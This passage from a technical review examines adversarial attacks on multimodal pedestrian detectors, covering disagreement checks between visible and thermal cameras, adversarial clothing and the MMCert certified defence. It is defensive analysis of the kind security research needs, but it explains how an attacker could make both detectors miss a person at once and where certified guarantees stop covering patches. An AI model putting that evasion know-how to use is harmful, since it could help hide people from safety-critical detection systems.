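The researchers calculated these adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the odd-one-out network and the fusion step, so the result is much stronger evidence than the tests against the clothing or CamoShift. However, PGD ran for only ten steps, and a longer search, or one that directly targeted the four probabilities, might do more damage.

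The odd-one-out network recognised 96.2 per cent of clean inputs on KITTI as clean and identified the altered source between 93.5 and 98.2 per cent of the time. On the cooking videos, where pictures, motion and sound have less in common, it recognised only 66.8 per cent of clean inputs. These mistakes did little harm, because two clean sources remained after one was left out.

Yang and colleagues limit their conclusions to digital attacks on a single source when there are at least three. They leave physical attacks and attacks on several sources to future work.

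### When two cameras disagree

With only two cameras, a disagreement between the detectors shows that at least one is wrong but not which one, because there is no majority. Suppose the thermal detector gives a score of 0.9 for a person and the colour detector gives 0.05 at the same place. A person in a misleading printed coat could produce those scores, but so could a warm hydrant. The reverse scores could come from a firefighter in insulating clothing or a life-sized photograph of a person on a bus shelter.

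When the colour and thermal cameras disagree, other information can help determine which to trust. At night, a low colour score is probably due to darkness. The Causal Mode Multiplexer resolves disagreements by discounting the thermal image's direct contribution, which suits the firefighter but may be wrong for someone in a printed coat. Radar or lidar can serve as a third source, provided that the attack doesn't affect it and that it can trigger braking without confirmation from the cameras.

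Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that a person may be there. How serious a drawback this is depends on how often the cameras disagree for innocent reasons. In the 2016 KAIST experiment, the two detectors together found 1,711 people, but 787 of them (46 per cent) were found by only one detector. Modern detectors should disagree less, but if two detectors each missed 10 per cent of people, with the same correlation of 0.43 between their misses, they would still disagree about roughly 10 per cent of people.

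If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears clothing that always causes a disagreement, there will be roughly a thousand innocent disagreements for each attack. Hydrants and trees will add more false alarms. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

A car can respond more mildly by slowing gently, priming the brakes and waiting for more frames or a radar confirmation. A lower speed gives the tracker more time to confirm someone who steps out from behind a van. A surveillance system can show both images to an operator, and a drone can look again from a different angle. These responses take time and attention, but the system doesn't have to decide which camera is right.

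Checking for disagreement between the visible and thermal detectors can fail against a joint attack, because their outputs match when both miss the person. In the digital tests of the 2026 clothing, the visible and thermal YOLOv11 detectors missed 98.8 and 99.4 per cent of people respectively, so their outputs can have differed for at most 1.8 per cent.

The physical clothing was less consistent. The two detectors missed the wearer in 61.2 and 64.4 per cent of cases, so the share in which exactly one found the wearer could be anywhere from 3 to 74 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.43, the share is about 27 per cent.

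An either-or system already reports anyone whom at least one detector finds, so checking for disagreement helps mainly when the final decision comes from a fused network or a rule that requires agreement. The check can't recover anyone whom both detectors miss. An attacker who knows about it can also optimise the attack to make both detectors fail at the same moment, accepting a somewhat weaker effect on one of them.

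### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, including attacks not yet invented. MMCert provides such a proof for models with several kinds of input.

The method keeps a small random sample of pixels from each image, discards the rest and runs the network on what remains. It repeats this many times and takes the most common label. An attacker who alters a few pixels can affect only the samples that include at least one of them. If the images have n₁ and n₂ pixels, each sample keeps k₁ and k₂ of them, and the attacker alters r₁ and r₂, the share of samples that avoid every altered pixel is approximately

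q = (1 − k₁/n₁)^r₁ · (1 − k₂/n₂)^r₂

At worst, all the remaining samples switch from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its original lead is at least 2(1 − q). In practice, the system estimates the lead from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence (99.9 per cent in the experiments) rather than certainty.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on finding the drivable road from colour and depth images, and on recognising emotions from video and sound. In the emotion task, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for over 40 per cent of test samples when an attacker could alter eight video frames and eight audio frames. An existing certified defence, designed for one type of input and extended to two, guaranteed none. When the attacker could alter ten of each, MMCert also guaranteed none.

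The guarantee holds however much each altered pixel changes, so in principle it covers a physical patch as well as a digital one, but only if the patch alters very few pixels. In the road experiment, each image had 465,750 pixels, and each sample kept 9,000 from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. With ten altered pixels in each image, q is 0.81 and the winning label needs a lead of 39 percentage points. Even if every sample gives the same label, the proof covers at most 35 altered colour pixels, or 322 altered depth pixels if the colour image is intact.

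A person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers 4,000 pixels, so 35 pixels is less than 1 per cent of that area. Keeping fewer pixels in each sample would raise the limit but give the network less information. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping fewer pixels from whichever input the attacker can alter more. This doesn't help much against clothing that changes most of a person's appearance in both the visible-light and thermal images.

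MMCert also cites certified defences designed for patches, but those cover models with a single kind of input. MMCert's own tests included neither thermal images nor detectors that draw boxes. Its proof for the road task applies to the label of each pixel, whereas a pedestrian detector has to propose a box, score it and remove duplicates. A certificate for a fused detector would have to guarantee that, under any attack within the limit, at least one box still overlaps the person enough and scores above the threshold.
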